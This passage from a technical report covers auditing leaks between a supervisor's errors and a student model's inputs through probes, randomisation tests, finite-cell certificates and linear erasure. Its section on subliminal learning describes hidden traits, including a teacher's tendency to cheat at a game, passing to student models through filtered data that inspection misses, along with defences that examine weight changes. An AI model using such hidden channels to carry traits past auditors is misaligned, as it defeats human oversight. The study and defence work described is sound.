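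McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a published proof that a popular neural-network method measures mutual information accurately from moderately sized samples. The method maximises a lower bound on mutual information, so a value near zero may mean that the leak is small or that the network failed to detect a larger one.

### Probes and the information a model can use

Most audits of texts and images train a probe and measure its accuracy on held-out items. Suppose the truth is fixed and half of 1,000 held-out items have the cue. Without a leak, any probe is right about half the time, and its accuracy would exceed 52.6 per cent by chance in about one audit in twenty.

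Whether a probe finds a real leak depends on the patterns it can learn. Suppose the cue is present when an answer has either headings or bullet points, but not both, and each feature appears in half the answers independently of the other. A probe that adds up a separate weight for each feature cannot predict the cue from this pattern, but a two-level decision tree given the same view predicts it perfectly.

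This suggests measuring a leak relative to a class of models. The usable information in a view is the amount by which the best model in the class improves its predictions of the cue when it receives the view as well as C:

usable information = (lowest average loss without V) − (lowest average loss with V).

If the class includes every possible function and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, this is the ordinary mutual information between S and V given C. For smaller classes it can be much less. For example, an encrypted copy of the cue determines the cue completely, but a model without the key can use almost none of that information.

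Processing a student's inputs can never increase the Shannon information they carry about the cues, but it can increase the usable information, as decryption does. So if an auditor finds no information about the cues with a simple probe, a student with many layers of processing may still find some.

An auditor can certify an upper limit on usable information if the class of models is small enough. Suppose the auditor fixes a million probes in advance and tests them all on the same 10,000 items. Hoeffding's inequality then gives 95 per cent confidence that no probe's true accuracy is more than 2.9 percentage points above its measured accuracy. If the best probe scores 51 per cent, the auditor can certify at that confidence level that none of the million has a true accuracy above 54 per cent. The method does not help with a class of networks that can memorise all 10,000 items, because some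 network in the class would score 100 per cent on them whether or not there was a leak.

### Probes that missed a leak

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) got a clean result from one probe, but a second probe contradicted it. They trained a network to turn each tweet into a list of numbers and predict its sentiment from that list. At the same time, they trained an adversary to predict the race of the tweet's author from the same numbers, and rewarded the network when the adversary failed. The race labels were estimated from location and wording. Both groups were equally common, so guessing would be right half the time.

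After 50 passes through the data, the adversary predicted race correctly 49.0 per cent of the time, which seemed to show that the numbers no longer carried information about race. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier, the attacker, with the same architecture as the adversary and on the same tweets. The attacker was correct on 56.0 per cent of about 10,000 tweets. The standard error for a sample of that size is half a percentage point, so chance cannot explain the gap. On tweets that had not been used to train the network or the adversary, the attacker's accuracy was 59.7 per cent.

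Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment with a network trained to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. The attacker's accuracy was 63.1 per cent, about nine points higher than the adversary's. These gaps probably arose because the adversary had to learn while the network kept changing to defeat it, whereas the attacker trained against a network that no longer changed. They also found that tweets the attackers consistently classified correctly tended to contain rarer words, which the network had fewer chances to adjust.

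Stronger adversaries removed some of the information, but no setting removed all of it. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8 per cent, and with ten the network could not learn its main task.

A probe can also fail because it is given too little of the input. In the SNLI dataset, a model has to decide whether a premise sentence implies a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Models given only the hypothesis do surprisingly well because of the annotators' writing habits. Researchers therefore labelled the pairs that these models get wrong as "hard" and treated them as free of shortcuts.

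In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1 to 74.6 per cent, so it solved 15 per cent of the hard pairs. In one of them, the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying and the extra word was "camera". That word does not logically imply a contradiction, but in the training data, children near cameras tend to be smiling.

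Feng and colleagues also built an artificial version in which two code words, one in each sentence, together determine the label. Each code word alone is compatible with all three labels, so no probe given only one sentence can find the pattern, but a model given both can score 100 per cent. An auditor who probes an answer's formatting and wording separately could miss a leak in the same way. The probe needs everything the student will receive, including the content the student is allowed to see.

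A probe's success is also easy to misread, because finding a cue in a student's inputs shows only that the student could use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took SNLI pairs that models could solve through shortcuts and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. A model trained on both sentences followed the new premise 76 to 90 per cent of the time for five of the six kinds of change, and 42 per cent of the time for the sixth. The model could have relied on the hypothesis alone, but mostly did not. However, training a student to match the supervisor's labels encourages it to use cues behind the supervisor's errors.

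### Traits that survive filtering

Subliminal learning is a more troubling case, because the student picks up something from the data that no inspection of the content reveals. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, then trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student often named the same animal as its favourite.

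The numbers in this set-up are outputs that the student learns to write, not inputs in its view. The set-up still tests the assumption that a student cannot learn from a trace that a careful inspector cannot find. Later experiments extended the effect to more worrying behaviour. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher tended to cheat at a game it played as an agent. Students trained only on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of their games.

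*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) comes closest to testing a supervisor whose labels carry a hidden preference. Students wrote lists of nonsense syllables or numbers, and a judge that had been made to prefer one animal scored the lists. The students saw only the scores. Of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, 17 showed a statistically significant shift towards the judge's preferred animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent.

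The hidden channel was simple. Judges scored syllables higher if they shared letters with the name of the judge's animal, and each animal also came with a slight preference for larger or smaller numbers. A filter for the word "elephant" would find nothing, but an auditor who knew to compare letter frequencies could easily find the pattern.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that in open-weight models the effect occurs only when training uses LoRA, a method that adjusts a small add-on to the model's weights, and disappears when training adjusts all the weights. The effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one case, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the prompt was the same as in training. With an empty prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9 per cent, not far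 above the original model's 8.9 per cent.

A trait usually passes from teacher to student only if both start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models and found no transfer in either direction. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from the other model family. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that another group transmitted a trait between different architectures by using ordinary text instead of numbers.

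This dependence on the starting model matters for auditors. If the student and supervisor share a model family but the auditor's probe comes from a different one, the probe may find nothing in data that still changes the student.

Testing the student's behaviour is not always enough either. Vo and colleagues passed a preference for owls down a chain of ten students, each trained on its predecessor's numbers. The last students mentioned owls in 21.1 per cent of their answers, compared with none of the original model's 300. Without the system prompt, these students never mentioned owls, but their internal activations were still shifted in the direction associated with the preference on every question. Adding one student's shift to the original model made it mention owls, even without the system prompt.

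A better audit examines the student itself. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, train copies of the student on several different datasets from one teacher and compare how the weights change. A hidden trait should push the weights the same way each time, even though the skills taught vary from dataset to dataset. They estimate that common direction, amplify it and read what the model then writes. On Qwen models, this revealed the teacher's favourite animal without their specifying what to look for. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also identifies such traits from the student's weight changes, without access to the training data.

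Egan and colleagues say their method is a screening procedure. It returns a direction whether or not there is a trait. If exaggerating that direction changes nothing, the auditor can rule out only traits that are unrelated to the tasks and that the teacher passes on more consistently than any skill.

### Leaks that the student can learn and the auditor cannot find

No probe can find the leak in the proof, and the student cannot learn it either, though this may not hold for every leak that probes miss. The coin flip for a new view is unrelated to the flips for earlier views, so a student that has never seen the view can only guess. On new items, the student behaves as though the supervisor's errors were random, even though the view determines them completely. The student may therefore come to no harm even though no test can certify independence.

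A student with more data than the auditor can learn from a dependence that the auditor's test misses. Suppose answers come from a million websites, and the supervisor favours those with a polished layout. The student sees only plain text, but each site's stock phrases identify it. Assume that one site's layout gives no clue to another's. If the auditor has a trusted set of 400 false answers, the chance that the set includes two from the same site is at most 8 per cent. If it doesn't, the layouts look like unrelated coin flips, so a test at the 5 per cent level has at most a 13 per cent chance of detecting the dependence. A student trained on 20 million labelled answers sees each site about 20 times and can learn which ones the supervisor favours.

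More capable students can cause the same problem. SWAG, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, was filtered with a group of classifiers to remove questions whose wrong answers were too easy to spot. Feng and colleagues point out that BERT, a much stronger language model, then solved the test easily. Some of that success may have come from real understanding, but filtering by weaker models had not shown that the test was free of shortcuts for a stronger one. A student that is stronger than its supervisor may also be stronger than any probe the auditor can train.

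Prior knowledge can also let a student recognise the cue after a handful of examples, while a probe trained from scratch would need thousands. For example, a student that has read much of the web may already know how a certain site lays out its pages, or which authors write carefully. The subliminal-learning experiments are an extreme case, since the relevant knowledge there is in the starting weights.

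All three problems shrink if the auditor uses the trained student as the probe. The student can learn from every label the supervisor has given, so the auditor needs trusted items only for the final test. Because the student's verdict on an answer is a single yes or no, the simple certificate for headings applies to it.

For example, suppose the supervisor accepted 300 of 1,000 false answers that the student did not see in training. The student accepts 12 per cent of those 300 and 10 per cent of the other 700. The difference is two percentage points with a standard error of about 2.2, so the auditor can state with 95 per cent confidence that the true difference is below six points.

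This certificate covers one trained student and one cut-off. A larger student, or the same one after further training, needs a new audit. The certificate also covers only answers like those in the trusted set, which people were able to check. If the student will mainly judge proofs too hard for people to check, the auditor has to assume that the supervisor's errors on those proofs are no easier to predict than its errors on simpler ones.

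## Guarantees obtained by design

A designer who controls how items reach the supervisor and the student can replace some assumptions about the data with facts about the procedure. The simplest way is to choose the cue at random.

### Drawing the cue at random

Suppose the designer removes all formatting from the answers and saves the plain text as the student's view. A random-number generator then picks a third of the answers. The supervisor sees that third with polished formatting and the rest without it. The text was fixed before the draw and did not influence it, so the cue S is independent of the view V at every sample size. The wording may still show that an answer originally had headings or tables, but the original formatting no longer determines what the supervisor sees.

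In the earlier example, the supervisor accepted 80 per cent of polished false answers and 5 per cent of unpolished ones. If polish is random, every false answer has the same 30 per cent chance of acceptance, so the noise is class-conditional and the student ranks the answers correctly.

The probability of polish may depend on C, provided the designer knows it. For example, the designer could polish half the answers from one exam and a fifth of those from another. S and V are then independent given the exam.

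Removing a misleading cue, where possible, is usually better than randomising it. Showing every answer without polish would cut the supervisor's acceptance of false answers from 30 to 5 per cent. Randomising is more useful for cues that have to take some value, such as who judges an answer, at what time of day, and in what order. The designer can choose each of these at random.

Independence of S and V is not enough if the supervisor's reaction to the cue depends on something the student can see. Suppose polish impresses the supervisor only in history answers. When polish is assigned at random, the supervisor accepts 30 per cent of false history answers and 5 per cent of false mathematics answers. A student that recognises the subject can learn this difference without knowing which answers had polish. The designer can check for such differences by measuring the effect of polish in each subject,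 but only for the subjects or other features they think to compare.

### Cues that nobody can assign

A designer can assign graders to proofs at random but cannot randomise what the graders believe. Suppose one grader in five wrongly believes that a certain step in a proof is valid. These graders accept 90 per cent of the invalid proofs that use the step, while the others accept 10 per cent. All graders accept 10 per cent of other invalid proofs. Under random assignment, graders accept 0.2×0.9 + 0.8×0.1 = 26 per cent of the invalid proofs that use the step. This is still higher than 10 per cent, so a student that reads the proofs can learn to favour the step. If every grader holds the belief, the acceptance rate is 90 per cent with or without random assignment.

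Length, tone and choice of words are also hard to randomise because they are part of the answer. A designer could have a language model rewrite half the answers in a more confident tone for the supervisor, and give the student the originals. But rewriting can add or fix mistakes, so the supervisor's label may be wrong for the original answer.

### Redrawing the cue to test for a leak

A fault in the software can break a randomised design. For example, if the program that removes formatting runs after the random headings are inserted and leaves a blank line in place of each one, the student's view reveals the cue.

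An auditor who knows the probabilities used in the draw can look for such faults with the conditional randomization test, which Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Panning for Gold*:

1. Choose a statistic that tends to be large when the cue and the view are related given C, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Compute it on the real data.
3. For each item, draw an artificial cue from the known distribution of S given that item's C, ignoring its view. Compute the statistic again with the artificial cues, including any training of the probe.
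4. Repeat step 3 K times.
5. Calculate the p-value as in the within-class shuffle, counting redraws instead of shuffles, and report a leak if it is at most 0.05.

If there is no leak, knowing the view does not change the distribution of S given C. The real list of cues and the K artificial lists are then K + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5 per cent for any statistic and sample size, for the same reason as in the within-class shuffle.

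The test works even if no value of C repeats, whereas shuffling within classes needs repeated values. C can be the full text of an answer, because the theorem on continuous C does not apply when the distribution of S given C is known. Passing the test does not prove independence. Saving every view before drawing any cues is a better safeguard.

The test can be slow. For one cue and 199 redraws, the auditor computes 200 statistics. With 1,000 possible cues and a 5 per cent limit on the chance of any false alarm, a simple correction requires a p-value of at most 0.00005 to flag a cue. That takes 19,999 redraws per cue, or about 20 million in total. Candès and colleagues consider the computation prohibitive for genetic studies with hundreds of thousands of variables. A faster version trains the probe once on separate items and only rescores it after each redraw, but it loses power because fewer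 items remain for the test.

### When the probabilities are estimates

If no one assigned the cue, the auditor has to estimate its distribution given C. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018) show in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* that using the estimate raises the false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions of the whole list of n cues. They also prove that this bound is nearly tight, because some statistic reaches it at some significance level.

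Small errors add up over many items. Suppose the auditor thinks each answer has a 50 per cent chance of having the cue, but the true chance is 51 per cent. The distance is about 0.25 for 1,000 items and 0.68 for 10,000. With 10,000 items, a test that counted the cues would raise a false alarm about 64 per cent of the time. An auditor would not look for a leak that way, however, and this error would hardly affect the correlation between the cue and the view. Berrett and colleagues expect simple statistics like correlation to be less sensitive than the worst case.

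They also propose a conditional permutation test, which reassigns the observed cues among the items instead of drawing new ones. Assignments that fit C better are more likely. To generate an assignment, the auditor pairs the items at random, decides whether to exchange the cues in each pair, then repeats this with new pairs. Suppose the first essay in a pair had an 80 per cent chance of having the cue and has it, while the second had a 20 per cent chance and lacks it. The current arrangement has a probability of 0.8×0.8 = 0.64, and the exchanged one 0.2×0.2 = 0.04. The auditor therefore exchanges the cues with probability 0.04/0.68, or about 6 per cent.

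Every permuted list has the same number of cues as the real one, so the one-percentage-point error described above has no effect. More generally, for a yes-or-no cue, the test stays exact if the estimated odds are wrong by the same factor for every item.

In simulations with 50 items and 20 variables in C, both tests gave too many false alarms when the auditor assumed a straight-line relation but the true one was curved. The permutation test often gave far fewer false alarms than the randomization test, with only slightly less power.

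An auditor can improve the estimate with extra items for which they know the cue and C but not the view. If the model for the cue has k parameters and is correct, the number of extra items, N, has to be much larger than n·k. For 1,000 tested items and 20 parameters, two million extra items could still let the false-alarm rate rise by about ten percentage points with the worst statistic, ignoring constants. In the simulations, which used correlation, the rate was already close to 5 per cent once N was larger than n. Without a correct model for the cue, the auditor must again assume that the cue's probability changes smoothly with C.

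Berrett and colleagues had plenty of extra data when they studied bicycle rentals in Washington. They used 149,912 rides to learn how long each route usually takes at a given time of day, then ran their tests on 7,346 others. Ride times on the same routes differed between members and casual users, with a p-value of 0.001, the smallest possible with 1,000 redraws. They found no clear effect of the day of the week.

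### Testing as the data arrive

An auditor may want to check each batch of items as it arrives and stop at the first sign of a fault. Checking an ordinary p-value after every batch raises the false-alarm rate, because each check is another chance to be wrong. In *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*, Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026) study tests that allow continuous checking.

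The auditor trains a model to predict some feature of the view, such as the number of blank lines, from the cue and C. For each new item, the auditor calculates the model's loss with the real cue and with a redrawn one, then multiplies a running score, which starts at 1, by

1 + λ·(loss with redrawn cue − loss with real cue),

where λ and the losses are between 0 and 1. Without a leak, the real and redrawn cues are interchangeable, so this factor averages 1. The score then has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, and the auditor can report a leak as soon as it does. If λ is 0.5 and the real cue lowers the loss by 0.2 each time, the score grows by 10 per cent per item and passes 20 after 32 items.

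Comparing two losses discards some information, but methods that are better in theory require an estimate of the whole distribution of the view, and errors in that estimate can do more harm than discarding the information. Reyero-Lobo and colleagues tried several tests on data about HIV mutations and drug resistance. Most of the tests that compare two losses detected a mutation with a small effect, while a test modelled on the theoretical optimum missed it. None of the tests falsely detected a mutation thought to be unimportant.

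They also improve on the worst-case bound for an estimated cue distribution. When there is no leak, a good model learns to ignore the cue, so it hardly matters whether the redrawn cues are realistic. For each item, their bound multiplies the error in the cue's distribution by the model's remaining sensitivity to the cue. If λ = 0.5 and these products add up to 0.2, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent rises to at most 5.5 per cent.

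*Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) does not require the cue's whole distribution. For a numerical cue S, the auditor predicts S once from C alone and once from C and the view, then adds a random residual to each prediction to get two artificial cues per item. The auditor feeds each artificial cue into a model that predicts the view and compares the two losses. Without a leak, the two predictions of S should be the same, so each artificial cue is equally likely to give the larger loss.

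This method trains and tests on all the items. In simulations with 300 items, it had more power than a test that split them. Its false-alarm guarantee is exact if the auditor knows both averages of S, but an auditor who knew the average given C and the view would already have most of the answer. For estimated averages, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the two sets of losses become similar as the sample grows, but they rely partly on a conjecture for the false-alarm rate.

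### A view with few possible values

Randomisation cannot certify a view if the cue is already part of the data. The designer can instead make the view so simple that an auditor can check every possible use of it.

Suppose the student learns only four yes-or-no facts about each answer, such as whether its arithmetic is correct and whether it cites a source. These facts have 16 possible combinations, or cells. A rule for accepting answers is a choice of which cells to accept, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. Let P(A) be the probability that a false answer with the cue falls in the set of cells A, and let Q(A) be that probability for a false answer without the cue. The total variation gap is the largest value of P(A) − Q(A) over all sets A. No student's acceptance rates for false answers with and without the cue can differ by more than this gap.

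An auditor with 5,000 trusted false answers of each kind can bound the gap. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that P(A) exceeds its observed value by at least ε is at most exp(−10,000ε²) for any one set. The probability that this happens for any of the 65,536 sets is therefore at most

65,536 · exp(−10,000ε²),

which is 0.025 when ε is 0.038. The same calculation limits how far Q(A) can fall below its observed value. With 95 per cent confidence, the true gap therefore exceeds the observed one by at most 0.077, or about 0.08. Applying the inequality directly to the difference P(A) − Q(A) reduces this margin to 0.053.

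If the cells were equally common, the observed gap would be about 0.03 by chance even without a leak. The auditor could then certify that the true gap is below about 0.11, or 0.08 with the smaller margin. The auditor would need a separate certificate for true answers.

The certificate becomes useless if there are too many cells. Twenty yes-or-no facts give 2²⁰ cells, or about a million, and the first margin grows to about 17, while the gap can never be more than 1. The observed gap would be uninformative too. If 10,000 answers are spread evenly over a million cells, hardly any two share a cell, so the observed gap is about 0.995 even without a leak. Reducing the smaller margin to 0.08 would take about 110 million items of each kind.

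Even when the gap is small, a rare cell can reveal the cue completely. If 5 per cent of false answers with the cue fall in a cell that contains no false answers without it, that cell adds only 0.05 to the gap, but a student can be certain of the cue whenever it sees that cell.

### Certificates for fair representations

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) uses a finite view to limit discrimination. A data owner wants to publish simplified records that others can use for predictions, while restricting how differently any classifier trained on them can treat two groups of people. Group membership corresponds to the cue, and the published record to the view.

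FARE sorts people into cells with a decision tree and gives everyone in a cell the same record. It chooses splits that separate the outcomes well while keeping the two groups mixed. Its certificate uses the fact that an adversary who guesses the group from the cell, with both groups weighted equally, is right with probability at most 1/2 plus half the total variation gap. The owner calculates an upper limit on that probability in three steps:

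1. Estimate how common each group is overall, with a confidence interval.
2. On separate data, calculate a confidence interval for the share of each group in every cell. This limits how well anyone can guess the group there.
3. On a third set of data, average these limits over the items and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

Doubling the result and subtracting 1 gives a certified limit on the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

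In one test on health records, with age as the sensitive attribute, a classifier trained on the cells was 79.3 per cent accurate. Its rates of positive predictions for the two age groups differed by 26.2 percentage points, below the certified limit of 39.1 points for any classifier using the cells. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers on the same cells, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and none exceeded the limit. Across their main experiments, the most accurate classifier using cells was at most 1.5 percentage points less accurate than one using the full records.

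The method gave looser certificates on five other prediction tasks. The observed gaps were at most 20 points, while the certified limits were between 48 and 73.

Age and health are related, so a gap of 26 points between age groups does not by itself show a leak in this report's sense. Jovanović and colleagues note that the same procedure works separately for each true outcome, and an auditor needs that version. Their records were tables of personal details. To use the method for essays or proofs, a designer would have to reduce each text to one of a few cells, and the student would lose the rest of the text.

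### Removing what a linear student can use

A designer who cannot accept so large a loss may choose to protect against only a limited class of students. Suppose the view is an embedding and the student can only compute weighted sums of its coordinates. If the average embedding is the same with and without a yes-or-no cue, the embedding does not help this linear student predict the cue, under any convex loss function.

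*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for making the averages equal with the smallest possible change, measured by average squared distance:

r(E) = E − Σ^(1/2) · P · Σ^(−1/2) · (E − μ).

E is the embedding, μ is its average and Σ is its covariance matrix. The formula first rescales the embedding so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P picks out the direction in which the averages with and without the cue differ. The formula then removes that direction and reverses the rescaling. The designer needs to know whether the cue is present in the items used to calculate the formula, but not in later ones.

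The averages are exactly equal only on the items used for the calculation, so a linear probe's failure on those items is not evidence that it would fail on new ones. On new items, the remaining squared difference between the averages is roughly proportional to the number of coordinates divided by the number of items used.

A nonlinear student can still recover the cue after LEACE. Suppose one coordinate is 0 when the cue is absent and +1 or −1 with equal probability when it is present. The coordinate's average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE changes nothing, but a student can recover the cue exactly by squaring the coordinate.

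LEACE also doesn't take the truth into account, which causes a different problem. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the cue and the truth are associated, no embedding can keep a linear signal about the truth while hiding the cue from linear students both overall and within each true class.

Suppose half the answers are true, and the cue appears on 80 per cent of true answers and 20 per cent of false ones. Suppose also that the view is a single number, 1 for true answers and 0 for false ones. The view gives no further information about the cue once the truth is known, but its average is 0.8 on answers with the cue and 0.2 on answers without it. LEACE therefore replaces every value with 0.5, which removes all information about the truth.

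A second version, which the LEACE paper calls Oracle LEACE, uses each item's cue to make a smaller change. Here it subtracts 0.3 if the cue is present and adds 0.3 if it is absent:

| | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| False answer | −0.3 | 0.3 |

Both columns now average 0.5, as intended. But the four numbers are all different, so a view that did not leak the cue within classes now reveals it completely.

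Even a view that is fully independent of the cue can reveal it to someone who also knows the truth. If the cue and the truth are separate fair coin flips, a view that shows only whether they match is independent of the cue, but anyone who knows the truth can work out the cue from it.

He, Li and colleagues therefore remove the differences in averages within each true class, which requires removing at most two directions. They tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays, where the true class was whether the patient had a collapsed lung and the cue was a chest tube, a common treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88 per cent of the images with a tube and 11 per cent of those without.

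After ordinary LEACE, an attacker with only the embeddings was worse at detecting tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis. Tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, so an auditor could have wrongly concluded from the first result that there was no leak. The new version restored most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost to LEACE, and the leak within diagnoses was about as large as before, within a margin set in advance. The new version offers no guarantee against nonlinear students.

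### Items that are too hard to check

The three approaches require different kinds of trust, and they differ most when people know the truth only for easier items than those the student will judge:

| | What the designer must trust | What the student loses | On items too hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cue | The draw, and that the view cannot change the cue's effect on the supervisor | Nothing from its view, but its labels may be noisier | The cue is still independent of the view |
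| Few cells | That trusted items are a fair sample | All differences within a cell | The certificate does not apply |
| Linear erasure | That the items used are a fair sample and the student is linear | One or two directions in the embedding | The averages may differ again |

A random draw works equally well on hard and easy items because it does not require the designer to know the truth. But the designer cannot measure how often the supervisor accepts true and false answers on the hard items. The student's ranking is correct only if the supervisor accepts true answers more often than false ones, and the right cut-off is unknown.

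For a view with few cells, the guarantee depends on the share of hard items. Suppose one false answer in ten is too hard to check, both with and without the cue, and the certified gap for the rest is 0.11. The overall gap is then at most 0.9×0.11 + 0.1, or about 0.20. The gap among the hard answers alone could be as large as 1.

A random cue and a small number of cells together partly solve this problem. If the designer draws the cue without regard to the truth, hard answers with the cue and hard answers without it contain the same mix of true and false answers, apart from chance. An auditor can then bound the gap between the views of the two groups without knowing which answers are true. This check would miss a leak only if the leak worked in opposite directions for true and false answers. That is unlikely for a fault such as blank lines left behind by headings, because the program that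 leaves them has no information about which answers are true.
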